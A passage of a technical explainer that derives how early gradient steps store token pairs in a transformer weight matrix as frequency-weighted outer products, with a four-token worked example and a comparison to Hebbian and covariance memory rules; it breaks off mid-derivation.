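# How early gradient steps store token pairs in transformer weight matrices, weighted by frequency

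## Weight matrices, embeddings and the next-token loss

A large language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece, or token. The network stores what it learns in its weights, which are numbers arranged in matrices, and training changes these numbers in small steps to improve its predictions. The effect of a step on a particular matrix is usually hard to predict, but a matrix whose output feeds directly into the next-token prediction is an exception, at least early in training. Each step adds to it a kind of tally of which tokens followed which in the training text, with common pairs weighted more than rare ones. Researchers call such a matrix an associative memory, meaning a store in which one item can be used to retrieve its partner.

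### From tokens to scores

The pieces of text are tokens, and the set of all tokens a model can handle is its vocabulary. Phuong and Hutter (2022), in *Formal Algorithms for Transformers*, show why the choice of tokens matters with the sentence "My grandma makes the best apple pie." Splitting it into characters gives a long sequence of 36 tokens. Splitting it into words gives only 7, but requires a very large vocabulary that still lacks any new word. In practice, models use sub-word tokens. The word "is" has its own token, fragments such as "ing" and "pre" are used in many words, and single characters cover whatever the other tokens don't. Let N be the number of tokens in the vocabulary.

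The model represents each token as a vector, a list of d numbers. The input embedding v_x is the vector for token x where it enters a given weight matrix. On the output side of the matrix, each token y has an output embedding u_y, also with d entries. To score y as a continuation, the model takes the inner product of its output vector and u_y, which means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. Two vectors of length 1 that point the same way have an inner product of 1, and two orthogonal vectors (vectors at right angles) have an inner product of 0.

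Between the two kinds of embedding stands the embedding-to-output matrix W, with d rows and d columns. Applied to v_x it returns another vector of d entries, W v_x, and the score of y is

u_y^T W v_x

where the T lays u_y on its side as a row, so that the whole expression is the inner product of u_y with W v_x. One input token thus yields N scores, one for each candidate next token. Much of the literature calls these scores logits. Much of it also writes vectors as rows and puts the matrix on the right, which changes the order of the symbols and nothing else.

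Scores can be any numbers, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities: it raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that

p̂(y|x) = exp(u_y^T W v_x) / Σ_k exp(u_k^T W v_x)

where k runs over the vocabulary. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, work through a toy vocabulary of four words that might continue "So long and thanks for". The scores 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that" become the probabilities 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. Only differences between scores matter here. Adding 10 to all four would leave the probabilities where they were, and four equal scores would give each word 0.25.

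### The loss and the gradient step

Language models are trained to reduce the cross-entropy loss, a single number that measures how bad a prediction is. At one position in the text, it equals minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. In the example, the loss is about 0.8 if "all" comes next and about 2.5 if "that" does. The loss is zero only when the model gives the correct token a probability of 1. A model that gives all N tokens in its vocabulary the same probability has a loss of log N, which is about 4.2 for a vocabulary of 65 characters.

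The loss that training tries to reduce is the average over all positions. Write p(x) for the token frequency, the share of positions at which x is the input token, and p(y|x) for the share of those positions at which y follows. For a model that predicts the next token from the current one through W, the average is

L(W) = − Σ_x Σ_y p(x) p(y|x) log p̂(y|x)

The next-token loss is a plain average over positions, so it weights tokens by frequency. A token that fills 5% of the positions supplies 5% of the terms, and one that appears once in a million positions supplies a millionth.

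L depends on all d² entries of W. Its gradient, ∇L(W), is a matrix of the same shape as W, and each entry of it gives the rate at which the loss rises as the matching entry of W rises. To lower the loss one moves the other way. A gradient step is the replacement

W ← W − η ∇L(W)

with a small positive number η, the learning rate, that sets how far to move. The matrix −η ∇L(W), the change that one step adds to W, is a *write*. In practice a training program estimates the gradient from a batch of B examples at a time, while much of the theory assumes unlimited data and uses the exact average.

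### Storing a pair in a matrix

Writes to a weight matrix consist of outer products. The outer product of u and v, written u v^T, is the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the i-th entry of u times the j-th entry of v. Multiplying this matrix by v gives u times the squared length of v, because (u v^T) v = u (v^T v). If v has length 1, the result is u. Multiplying the matrix by any vector orthogonal to v gives zero. A single outer product therefore acts as a one-item memory that returns u when given v.

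*Sharp Capacity Scaling of Spectral Optimizers in Learning Associative Memory* (Kim, Nichani and colleagues, 2026) illustrates such pairs with countries and their capitals. Two dimensions are enough to show how a matrix stores one pair. If France has the input embedding v = (1, 0) and Paris has the output embedding u = (0.6, 0.8), their outer product u v^T has the rows (0.6, 0) and (0.8, 0). Multiplying this matrix by v gives (0.6, 0.8), the output embedding of Paris.

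Now add a second pair to the same four numbers. Japan has the input embedding (0, 1) and Tokyo the output embedding (0.8, −0.6), so their outer product has the rows (0, 0.8) and (0, −0.6). The sum of the two matrices is

W = [ 0.6  0.8 ; 0.8  −0.6 ]

with the semicolon between rows. France still returns (0.6, 0.8), and Japan returns (0.8, −0.6). In terms of scores, presenting France gives Paris 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1 and Tokyo 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0, and presenting Japan gives the reverse. Both pairs occupy the same matrix and neither disturbs the other.

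The number that multiplies an outer product is its coefficient, and it becomes the score of the pair stored by that product. If a matrix stores France with Paris at coefficient 3 and Japan with Tokyo at coefficient 1, Paris scores 3 after France and Tokyo scores 1 after Japan. With these two cities as the only candidates, softmax gives the correct city a probability of 0.95 after France and 0.73 after Japan, so the pair with the larger coefficient is predicted more confidently.

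All of this assumed that the input embeddings are orthogonal, and a two-dimensional space has room for at most two mutually orthogonal embeddings. Suppose instead that Japan's vector is (0.6, 0.8), so its inner product with France's is 0.6, and that both coefficients are 1. France then gives Paris a score of 1 and Tokyo a score of 0.6. Tokyo's score is crosstalk from the other stored pair. Paris still scores higher, but if the coefficient on Japan and Tokyo were 3, Tokyo would score 1.8 and France would retrieve Tokyo. Real vocabularies usually have far more tokens than the embeddings have dimensions, so some overlap is unavoidable, and the theory relies on random vectors with many entries being nearly orthogonal.

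### Where the matrix sits in a transformer

The transformer, the standard design for language models, is a stack of 12 to 96 or more repeated blocks (Jurafsky and Martin, *Speech and Language Processing*, 2025). Each block has an attention layer, which brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and a feed-forward layer, which works on each position separately. The unembedding, the matrix that holds all the output embeddings, follows the last block and produces the scores.

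The residual stream connects these parts. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, define it as the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all previous layers. Each position has a vector of d entries that starts as the token's embedding, and every layer computes something from the current vector and adds the result to it. Since the unembedding is linear, the final scores split into a sum with one contribution from the embedding and one from each layer, if we ignore the normalisation steps that rescale the vector along the way. This additivity is why it makes sense to study a single matrix. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) explicitly relies on it, keeping the matrix and the final scoring stage and replacing everything before them with given embeddings.

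One natural home for W is the feed-forward layer. In a full transformer this layer has two matrices with a nonlinear function between them; in the original model of 2017 the first expanded 512 numbers to 2,048 and the second brought them back to 512. Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023), in *Birth of a Transformer*, replace it with a single d-by-d matrix, so that the layer adds W v_x to the stream. If no other layer contributes, the score of y after x is

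u_y^T v_x + u_y^T W v_x

and the second term is the one from before. The first term is what Elhage and colleagues call the direct path, from embedding to unembedding with no layer in between. In an ordinary model training shapes that path too, and they find that it often helps to represent pairs such as "Barack" and "Obama" that no general grammatical rule covers. With random embeddings that never change, it stays near zero, and knowledge about pairs has to go into W.

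W can also be the output matrix of an attention layer. Attention takes vectors from the current and earlier positions, multiplies each by a value matrix, forms a weighted average, and multiplies that average by the output matrix before adding the result to the stream. A token's input embedding here is its vector *after* the value matrix, since that is what W acts on. Bietti and colleagues leave the value matrix at its random starting values. Such a matrix sends each embedding to a new vector of about the same length, nearly orthogonal to the old one, so each token still has its own recognisable vector. This case is more complicated than the feed-forward example because the input to W mixes many tokens instead of representing just one.

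### The claim and its origin

Each step of gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss changes a matrix W between fixed input and output embeddings by adding a weighted sum of outer products u_y v_x^T, one for each pair of an input token x and a next token y. At the start of training, the weights depend on how often the pairs occur in the data, so token counts are enough to predict the first steps.

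The source of the claim is Lemma 1 of Bietti and colleagues, whose symbols for the two embeddings are w_E(x) and w_U(y). The lemma gives a formula for the gradient and then the form of the matrix after any number of steps:

W = α_0 W_0 + Σ_x Σ_y α_xy u_y v_x^T

W_0 is the matrix before training, and the α_xy are coefficients that change during training. The factor α_0 is 1 unless training uses weight decay, which shrinks all weights at each step and makes α_0 fall over time. This form holds exactly for as long as the embeddings stay fixed, even late in training. The rule for the coefficients applies only early in training, because it comes from evaluating the gradient at a matrix that still gives every next token the same probability.

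In any linear layer, a gradient step on one example adds one outer product to the weight matrix, whatever the task. *VisionHOPE* (2026), a paper on image models, describes this step as a write to memory, with the input vector as the address and the negative of the error signal as the content. In next-token prediction with fixed embeddings, the inputs also come from a finite list of token vectors, and the error signal is a combination of output embeddings with probabilities as weights. Each term in the update therefore corresponds to a pair of tokens that a person can look up in the corpus.

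The lemma requires fixed embeddings, but they don't have to be random. Bietti and colleagues freeze them at random values in their experiments because random high-dimensional vectors overlap little, which makes the stored pairs easy to read back. Freezing the embeddings also lets them avoid the harder problem of how a network learns them. Ordinary training changes the embeddings along with every other weight, as Jurafsky and Martin note, so the lemma is an approximation for a real language model, and its accuracy has to be measured.

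The idea of storing pairs as summed outer products is decades older than the transformer, and researchers still use this set-up. Kim and colleagues use it to compare optimisers, the rules that turn a gradient into a change of weights. *When and How Does Muon Precondition?* (2026) also uses it to compare optimisers, and writes the whole gradient as one matrix product in which the token frequencies form a separate factor.

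The account is appealing because it links corpus statistics to a network's weights without anyone having to run the training. Counting pairs takes one pass over the text. Im, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*, extend the idea to attention-based transformers in which all the weight matrices train together. They prove that after s small steps the output matrix is close to s times η times a table of pair frequencies, from which they subtract what each pair would get if all next tokens were equally likely. Someone who wants to know why a model links "bird" with "flew" can therefore start from the corpus. If the trained weights differ from the table, something other than pair counts must have produced the difference.

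## Deriving the gradient and computing the first write from token counts

The table of pair frequencies comes from the gradient of the next-token loss with respect to W. Bietti and colleagues derive this gradient in a few lines in the proof of their Lemma 1, using the derivative of the softmax, the chain rule and an average over the data.

### From one position to the whole corpus

Consider one training position, with input token x and next token y, and write s_k = u_k^T W v_x for the score of candidate k. The loss at this position is

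ℓ = −s_y + log Σ_k exp(s_k)

A small increase in s_k raises the logarithm at the rate exp(s_k) / Σ_j exp(s_j), and this ratio is the softmax probability p̂(k|x). The term −s_y matters only when k is the token that came next, and there it contributes −1. The derivative is therefore

∂ℓ/∂s_k = p̂(k|x) − 1[k = y]

where 1[k = y] equals 1 if k is the correct token and 0 if it isn't. In the "So long and thanks for" example, "all" has a probability of 0.44. If it comes next, the derivatives are −0.56 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your" and 0.08 for "that". They add up to zero, because the probabilities add up to 1 and exactly one token is correct. A gradient step goes against these numbers, so it pushes up the score of "all" and pushes down "the", the strongest wrong candidate, more than the other two.

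Each score is linear in W. Multiplied out, s_k is a sum over all d² entries of W, in which the entry in row i and column j appears once, times the i-th entry of u_k and the j-th entry of v_x. The derivative of s_k with respect to that entry is the product of these two numbers. The d² products together form the outer product u_k v_x^T, so the chain rule gives

∇ℓ = Σ_k (p̂(k|x) − 1[k = y]) u_k v_x^T

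The last step is the average over positions. All positions with input x share the same probabilities and the same outer products, and differ only in which token came next. Averaging 1[k = y] over them gives p(k|x). Weight each input by its frequency p(x), flip the sign, write y for the candidate, and the result is

−∇L(W) = Σ_x Σ_y p(x) [p(y|x) − p̂(y|x)] u_y v_x^T

This is the gradient formula of Lemma 1. The bracket is the prediction error, which is the true probability of y after x minus the model's probability. One gradient step adds η times the sum to W. A pair's "coefficient" is the frequency of the input token x times the prediction error, excluding η. The coefficient is large when x is common and the model assigns y too low a probability. It is negative when the model's probability is too high and zero when it is correct.

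The averaging step works because the prediction depends on x alone. Inputs that mix several embeddings need a separate treatment.

### What holds for any linear layer

The gradient for a single position factors into two vectors. Collecting the output embeddings gives

−∇ℓ = e v_x^T, with e = u_y − Σ_k p̂(k|x) u_k

The vector e is the error signal. *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?* (2022) notes that any linear layer trained by gradient descent accumulates such products of error signal and input. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) derives the layer's output for a new input x, which is W_0 x plus a weighted sum of all the past error signals. The signal from training input x_t has the weight x_t^T x, so training inputs that resemble the new one count for more. Computing the output this way is impractical because the sum has one term for every training example the layer ever received.

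The error signal is simpler in next-token prediction through a single matrix than in a middle layer of a deep network, where it depends on all the layers above and needn't correspond to anything a person could name. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) derives the gradient with respect to the vector that enters the output layer as a weighted sum of output embeddings. Each embedding's weight is the model's probability for that token, minus 1 if the token is correct. With N output embeddings and N input embeddings, training can involve at most N² different outer products however long it lasts, which is 4,225 for a vocabulary of 65 characters.

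The error signal also has a second form that shows how clean a single write is. Cabannes, Dohmatob and Bietti (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Associative Memories*, write it as

e = (1 − p̂(y|x)) (u_y − ε)

where ε is the average of the *other* output embeddings, weighted by the probabilities the model gives them. When these probabilities are roughly even and the embeddings are random vectors of length 1, the terms in ε largely cancel, and its squared length is about 1 over the number of output tokens. With 50,000 tokens, ε has a length of about 0.0045, while u_y has a length of 1. Each example then writes an almost pure copy of its own pair, scaled by the probability that the model failed to give to the correct token.

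### Why every later matrix has the same form

By Lemma 1, W is still α_0 W_0 plus a sum of outer products with coefficients α_xy after any number of gradient steps. The proof is by induction. The form holds before training, with α_0 = 1 and every α_xy = 0. The next gradient is a sum of the same outer products, so subtracting it changes the numbers α_xy and nothing else. Weight decay of strength λ multiplies the whole matrix by 1 − ηλ. The complete update is

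α_0 ← (1 − ηλ) α_0

α_xy ← (1 − ηλ) α_xy + η p(x) [p(y|x) − p̂(y|x)]

and the form survives. With a learning rate of 1 and λ = 0.0001, the weight decay that Bietti and colleagues use, plain gradient descent would leave α_0 at 0.90 after 1,000 steps. Momentum, which adds a share of earlier gradients to the current one, also preserves the form, because a sum of such sums is another one.

When the vocabulary is larger than d, random embeddings span the whole space, so every d-by-d matrix can be written as a weighted sum of outer products u_y v_x^T in infinitely many ways. Knowing that a matrix has this form therefore tells us very little on its own, and the useful part of the lemma is the rule for the coefficients.

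The remaining term comes from W_0, whose entries are usually independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1/d. The score it gives to a pair, u_y^T W_0 v_x, is a sum of d² random terms. The term for row i and column j has a variance of 1/d times the squares of the i-th entry of u_y and the j-th entry of v_x. For embeddings of length 1, these variances add up to 1/d, so the score is typically about 1/√d in size, or about 0.09 for d = 128, the value Bietti and colleagues use in most of their experiments. The initial probabilities then mostly lie within about 10% of 1/N, and the first coefficients hardly differ from those of a model that starts at exactly 1/N. Adding the W_0 term to a stored score of 2 still gives roughly 2.

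For rare pairs, 0.09 is not small. If a pair fills one position in 10,000, a step with η = 10 adds only about 0.001 to its score, and the random part is almost ninety times larger. The random part obscures this pair until many more steps have added up, but subtracting a saved copy of W_0 removes it.

### The first step from zero

Setting W = 0 at the start removes the random part altogether. Kim and colleagues begin there, and so does the lemma on the first gradient step by Im and colleagues. Every score is zero, the softmax gives each of the N tokens a probability of 1/N, and the coefficient of a pair becomes

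c(x, y) = p(x) [p(y|x) − 1/N] = p(x, y) − p(x)/N

where p(x, y) is the joint frequency, the share of all positions at which x is the input and y comes next. To compute it from a corpus, count how often y follows x, subtract one N-th of the number of times x occurs as an input, and divide by the number of positions.

The subtracted baseline, p(x)/N, is what the pair's joint frequency would be if all tokens followed x equally often. A pair gets a positive coefficient when y follows x more than 1/N of the time. With a vocabulary of 50,000, this threshold is so low that if x occurs fewer than 50,000 times in the corpus, any token that follows it even once gets a positive coefficient. Pairs that never occur get a slightly negative coefficient, −p(x)/N. In a tiny vocabulary the threshold is high, and a pair can occur several times and still get a negative coefficient.

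There are N² baseline terms, but they amount to a single outer product. Let ū be the plain average of all the output embeddings and v̄ the average of the input embeddings weighted by token frequency. Then the matrix after one step is

W_1 = η [Σ_x Σ_y p(x, y) u_y v_x^T − ū v̄^T]

so a program that predicts the first write only needs the pairs that occur, plus one correction.

Im and colleagues prove their version by counting token pairs. They represent each token by a vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, and stack the vectors of a training sequence into one table for the inputs and another for the next tokens. Multiplying the transposed first table by the second gives a table of how many times each token followed each other token. With these embeddings, u_y v_x^T has one nonzero entry, and the weight matrix after the first step equals the table of coefficients times η.

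Adding up the coefficients in two directions helps to show what the write contains. For one input x, the sum over all next tokens is

Σ_y c(x, y) = p(x) (1 − 1) = 0

since the true probabilities and the model's probabilities both add up to 1. This is true at every later step as well. Cabannes, Şimşek and Bietti (2024), in *Learning Associative Memories with Gradient Descent*, express the same fact by writing each example's gradient in terms of differences between output embeddings, u_z − u_y. One consequence is that adding the same vector to all the output embeddings would leave the write as it was.

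For one output y, the sum over all inputs is

Σ_x c(x, y) = p(y) − 1/N

where p(y) is the share of positions at which y is the next token. This is how much more common y is overall than an average token, and generally it isn't zero. If all inputs had the same embedding v, the matrix could not tell them apart, and the write would collapse to η Σ_y [p(y) − 1/N] u_y v^T, which is a memory for overall token frequency and nothing else. With embeddings that differ but share a common component, that component picks up the same overall frequencies. So the first write mixes two facts about a next token: how common it is in general and how much more common it is after x.

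*The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) separates the two by starting with a model that predicts each next token at its overall frequency instead of at 1/N. Substituting p̂(y|x) = p(y) into the gradient formula gives the coefficient p(x, y) − p(x)p(y), the correlation between input and output, which now sums to zero over either x or y. A language model that starts from small or random weights doesn't begin with these overall frequencies, so it has to learn them in the same steps as the pairs.

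### A worked example with four tokens

In this example, the vocabulary is "the", "cat", "sat" and "on", and the training set has 100 pairs. "The" is followed by "cat" 40 times, by "sat" 5 times and by "on" 5 times. "Cat" is followed by "sat" 30 times, "sat" by "on" 15 times, and "on" by "the" 5 times. The four input tokens therefore have frequencies of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05. Dividing these by N = 4 gives baselines of 0.125, 0.075, 0.0375 and 0.0125.

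For "the" and "cat", the coefficient is 0.40 − 0.125 = 0.275. The full table has inputs in rows and next tokens in columns:

| Input | the | cat | sat | on | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | −0.125 | 0.275 | −0.075 | −0.075 | 0 |
| cat | −0.075 | −0.075 | 0.225 | −0.075 | 0 |
| sat | −0.0375 | −0.0375 | −0.0375 | 0.1125 | 0 |
| on | 0.0375 | −0.0125 | −0.0125 | −0.0125 | 0 |
| Sum | −0.20 | 0.15 | 0.10 | −0.05 | 0 |

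Each row sums to zero, and each column sums to its output token's overall frequency minus 0.25. For example, "cat" is the next token at 40 of the 100 positions, so its column sums to 0.40 − 0.25 = 0.15.

Two pairs with the same count can get different coefficients. The pairs "the sat" and "on the" both occur 5 times, but their coefficients are −0.075 and 0.0375. The first is negative because "sat" follows "the" only one time in ten, less often than if all four tokens were equally likely. The second is positive because only "the" ever follows "on".

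Now let the four input embeddings be orthonormal, meaning that each has length 1 and any two are orthogonal, and likewise the four output embeddings. There is no crosstalk, so the score of y after x is exactly η c(x, y). A step with η = 10 has this effect on the four main pairs:

| Pair | Count | Coefficient | Score after the step | Probability before | Probability after | True probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
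| the → cat | 40 | 0.275 | 2.75 | 0.25 | 0.927 | 0.80 |
| cat → sat | 30 | 0.225 | 2.25 | 0.25 | 0.870 | 1 |
| sat → on | 15 | 0.1125 | 1.125 | 0.25 | 0.599 | 1 |
| on → the | 5 | 0.0375 | 0.375 | 0.25 | 0.355 | 1 |

We can check the first row from the scores after "the", which are −1.25, 2.75, −0.75 and −0.75. Their exponentials are 0.287, 15.643, 0.472 and 0.472, which add up to 16.874, and 15.643 divided by 16.874 is 0.927. The average loss falls from log 4, or 1.39, to 0.56. The lowest possible loss on these pairs is 0.32, because "the" has three continuations and the input doesn't determine which one follows.

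The model already predicts the most common continuation for all four inputs, but its confidence rises with the input's frequency. "Cat", "sat" and "on" each have only one continuation in the data, so their continuations are equally predictable. The model gives them different probabilities (0.870, 0.599 and 0.355) only because "cat" is twice as common as "sat" and six times as common as "on". After "the", the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.927, which is above the true figure of 0.80, so the next step will reduce that pair's weight.

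The baseline drops out of these probabilities. It is the same for all four candidates after a given input, and softmax ignores a constant added to every score, so

p̂(y|x) = exp(η p(x, y)) / Σ_k exp(η p(x, k))

after one step from zero. For an input with a single continuation this is exp(η p(x)) / (exp(η p(x)) + N − 1), or 20.09/23.09 = 0.870 for "cat". The cancellation needs orthonormal output embeddings. When they overlap, the baseline's average vector ū has a different inner product with each candidate, and it shifts the scores unevenly.

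The same formula gives the correct token a lower probability when the vocabulary is larger than four words. Suppose the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, and one input token fills 5% of positions and is always followed by the same token. Raising that next token's probability to one half in a single step would take η p(x) of about 10.8, and therefore a learning rate of about 216. With smaller steps, the correct token still gets the highest score, but its probability stays low.

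The starting point matters for the smaller entries in the table. Starting from zero, the coefficients for "the sat" and "the on" are both −0.075. If the model began at the overall word frequencies, they would be 0.05 − 0.50 × 0.35 = −0.125 for "the sat" and 0.05 − 0.50 × 0.20 = −0.05 for "the on". "The sat" would be more negative because "sat" is more common overall than "on", so its frequency after "the" falls further below what the overall frequencies predict.

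### The choices behind the calculation

The derivation holds the embeddings fixed and lets only W change. If W is the only route from input to output, this doesn't affect the first step from W = 0, because the embeddings wouldn't move even if they were trainable. The gradient with respect to an output embedding is a multiple of the vector that enters the output layer, as *Tracing the Representation Geometry* also derives, and that vector is W v_x = 0. The gradient with respect to the input embedding contains a factor of W, so it is zero too. In a real transformer, the residual stream also carries the token's own embedding past W, so the output embeddings start to move immediately.

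Im and colleagues find a similar effect for the rest of an attention-based model. When all its trained matrices start at zero, the attention weights, value matrix and position weights have exactly zero gradient at the first step. Only the output matrix changes, and the count table describes that change exactly.

The derivation also omits normalisation. Bietti and colleagues work out the gradient when the model rescales W v_x to length 1 before scoring. This rescaling removes the part of each update that points along the current W v_x and divides the rest by that vector's length. With a random initial W, this changes almost nothing, since W_0 v_x has a length of about 1 and is nearly orthogonal to every output embedding. If W starts at exactly zero, the gradient is undefined because it would require dividing by zero.

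The derivation also holds for a step on a batch, with the batch's frequencies in place of p(x) and p(y|x). Suppose a batch of 10 pairs from the example contains "the cat" 5 times, "cat sat" 3 times and "sat on" twice. The coefficients of these pairs are 0.375, 0.225 and 0.15. "On" never appears as an input, so all four of its coefficients are zero, and the step leaves the probability of every token after "on" at 0.25. About 60% of random batches of 10 pairs contain no pair starting with "on", compared with 0.6% of batches of 100.

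The step lowers the scores of tokens that are missing as outputs. "The" is never the next token in that batch, so its score falls after each of the three inputs that do occur. An absent input has coefficients of zero, but when embeddings overlap, the writes for other inputs can still change its scores through crosstalk.

With large batches, the gap between the two calculations is small for common pairs. Bietti and colleagues use batches of 512 sequences of 256 characters, or about 131,000 positions, so a pair with a frequency of one in a thousand appears about 131 times in each batch. Cabannes, Dohmatob and Bietti also associate storage in proportion to frequency with a single step on a large batch.

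Plain gradient descent writes nothing for inputs absent from a batch. *When and How Does Muon Precondition?* points out that momentum can still change the scores for these inputs, because it carries over gradients from earlier batches. The paper also gives a two-pair example for SignSGD, which keeps only the sign of each gradient entry. Depending on how the embeddings are rotated, a batch that contains only the common pair can make SignSGD lower the rare pair's correct score relative to the wrong one. An optimiser can also remove the frequency weighting. Kim and colleagues note that if the embeddings were orthogonal, Muon, which evens out the strength of the gradient's different directions, would give all pairs about the same coefficient in its first step.

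Starting from W = 0, the learning rate η multiplies every score by the same factor, so it doesn't affect which token scores highest after the first step, whether or not the embeddings overlap. It does change the probabilities. With η = 1 in the example, the four main pairs reach only 0.325, 0.310, 0.279 and 0.259. With η = 100, the weakest of them, "on the", reaches 0.98, but the average loss rises to 3.5, well above the 1.39 that uniform predictions give. The whole increase comes from the ten positions where "the" precedes "sat" or "on", to which the model now assigns probabilities near zero.

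Cabannes, Şimşek and Bietti observe that one very large gradient step can learn every association when the embeddings are orthogonal. Each input in their data has exactly one correct output, so overconfidence doesn't raise the loss. In ordinary text, most tokens have many possible continuations, and a step large enough to produce confident predictions for rare inputs will badly overshoot on common ones.

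## Comparing the first write with Hebbian storage

Apart from its baseline, the first write from W = 0 is a matrix of pair counts. Models of memory in the brain produced matrices of this kind decades before the transformer, without a loss function or gradient. Comparing these matrices with the first write shows which part of the write comes from counting and which part comes from the softmax.

### Hebb's rule and the first matrix memories

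In 1949 the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed that a connection between two nerve cells grows stronger when the first cell repeatedly helps fire the second. In the usual mathematical form of Hebb's rule, the change in a connection is proportional to the product of the sending (presynaptic) and receiving (postsynaptic) cells' activities. If a group of sending cells has activities v and a group of receiving cells has activities u, the changes to the connections between them are proportional to the outer product u v^T.

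The rule doesn't specify what makes the receiving cell fire during storage. A review reprinted in Willshaw's *Models of Distributed Associative Memory* (1971) explains this with three cells. Cell B has a fixed connection to cell C that always makes C fire. Cell A also connects to C, at first without effect. If an impulse from A arrives just as B makes C fire, A's connection strengthens, and from then on A may make C fire without B. B therefore imposes the correct response during storage, which A can later retrieve.

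*Non-Holographic Associative Memory* (Willshaw, Buneman and Longuet-Higgins, 1969) describes the associative net, a model of memory made of a grid of input and output lines with a switch at each crossing. Storing a pair of patterns turns on every switch where an active input line meets an active output line. Switches stay on once turned on, so storing a pair ten times leaves the net in the same state as storing it once. The net follows Hebb's idea of strengthening connections between cells that are active together, but it doesn't record how often a pair was stored.

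Storage becomes weighted by frequency when numbers that can grow replace the switches. In *Correlation Matrix Memories*, Kohonen (1972) stores a key vector q and its associated data x by adding c x q^T to a matrix, where c is a constant. The stored items may be successive moments in time, so a pair that occurs at ten moments adds ten equal terms. In *A Simple Neural Network Generating an Interactive Memory*, Anderson (1972) builds the same kind of sum from two groups of neurons, adding one matrix for each association.

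The 100 training pairs made from "the", "cat", "sat" and "on" show the difference. With one input line and one output line per word, the associative net turns on 6 of its 16 switches, and after "the", the words "cat", "sat" and "on" tie with one pulse each. Kohonen's matrix with c = 1 gives them 40, 5 and 5. The switches have one advantage for rare pairs, since repeating a common pair doesn't increase its crosstalk.

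Kohonen also suggests using the matrix to classify patterns. Each class has one output element, which is 1 during storage if the pattern belongs to that class and 0 otherwise. At recall, the element with the largest value gives the class. Next-token prediction has the same structure if we treat every token in the vocabulary as a class.

### Matching the terms

When W = 0, a single training position with input x and next token y adds this to the matrix:

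η (u_y − ū) v_x^T

where ū is the plain average of all the output embeddings. The input embedding v_x corresponds to the presynaptic activity, and η to Kohonen's constant c. The output embedding u_y corresponds to the postsynaptic activity, which the training text imposes just as cell B imposes firing on cell C. Without this, nothing would happen. A zero matrix returns W v_x = 0, so a Hebbian rule that used the matrix's own output as the postsynaptic activity would multiply v_x by zero at every step.

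Subtracting ū is partly like measuring each neuron's activity as a deviation from its resting rate, as Anderson's model does. Neurons can't fire at negative rates, but deviations can be negative, so the entries of an activity pattern can average zero. Anderson wants this because it gives nearly the best ratio of signal to noise at recall. In the gradient, the entries of ū replace the resting rates on the output side. If each of the four words has its own output cell, the cell for the correct word has an activity of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 and the other three have −0.25. The gradient subtracts nothing from the input embedding, whereas Anderson's model measures both input and output neurons from their resting rates.

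Anderson also explains why the input pattern should be the second factor in the product. Suppose the memory stores a vector h in place of the input f. Presenting f again produces a signal of f · h, while the noise that h adds to the recall of other items depends on the length of h. For a given length, the signal is largest when h points in the same direction as f. Gradient descent arrives at the same product because, among all changes to W of a given overall size, the one proportional to u_y v_x^T raises the score u_y^T W v_x the most.

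### The covariance rule

Some later models use the covariance rule, a version of Hebb's rule that subtracts from each cell's activity its average over the data, on both sides of the connection. Let m be the average output embedding weighted by how often each token comes next, and v̄ the average input embedding weighted by token frequency. The covariance rule then stores

Σ_x Σ_y p(x, y) (u_y − m)(v_x − v̄)^T = Σ_x Σ_y p(x, y) u_y v_x^T − m v̄^T

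The first write differs from this expression only in the output average it subtracts. It uses ū, which counts every token once, instead of m, which gives common tokens more weight. Subtracting v̄ from the inputs changes nothing, because the deviations u_y − m average to zero over the data and the terms containing v̄ on the left-hand side cancel.

For a single pair, the coefficient in the first write exceeds the one in the covariance rule by p(x) [p(y) − 1/N]. The two agree for every pair if all tokens are equally common as next tokens. For example, if the data consist of four one-to-one pairs that each fill a quarter of the positions, both rules give each of these pairs a coefficient of 0.25 − 0.0625 = 0.1875 and every other pair −0.0625.

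Ordinary text is much less even, and so are the 100 training pairs:

| Pair | Plain Hebbian sum | First write | Covariance rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| the → cat | 0.40 | 0.275 | 0.20 |
| cat → sat | 0.30 | 0.225 | 0.195 |
| sat → on | 0.15 | 0.1125 | 0.12 |
| on → the | 0.05 | 0.0375 | 0.0475 |
| the → on | 0.05 | −0.075 | −0.05 |
| the → sat | 0.05 | −0.075 | −0.125 |
| the → the | 0 | −0.125 | −0.025 |

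The covariance rule gives "the the", which never occurs, a higher coefficient than "the on" or "the sat", which each occur five times. This is because "the" rarely follows any word, so its absence after "the" is unremarkable. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* obtains the same coefficients by starting the model at the overall frequencies. The plain sum and the first write both rank the continuations of "the" correctly.

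### An exact match on the correlation loss

One loss function gives the plain Hebbian sum with no baseline at all. The correlation loss rewards a high score for the correct token and ignores the scores of all the others:

L_corr(W) = − Σ_x Σ_y p(x, y) u_y^T W v_x

Since this is linear in W, its gradient is the same at every W, and each step adds exactly η Σ_x Σ_y p(x, y) u_y v_x^T. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024) use this in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* for a list of associations in which each input has one correct output and counts once. A single step then gives the equally weighted sum, which can store a number of pairs nearly proportional to d². If the loss weights pairs by their corpus frequencies, the same step gives the frequency-weighted sum.

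The correlation loss would be a poor objective for a language model. It has no minimum, so training can lower it forever by making W larger, and a hundred steps from zero simply give a hundred times the first write. It is useful because cross-entropy closely resembles it near W = 0. When all the scores are small, the logarithm in the cross-entropy loss is approximately log N plus the average score, so the loss at one position is

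ℓ ≈ log N − (u_y − ū)^T W v_x

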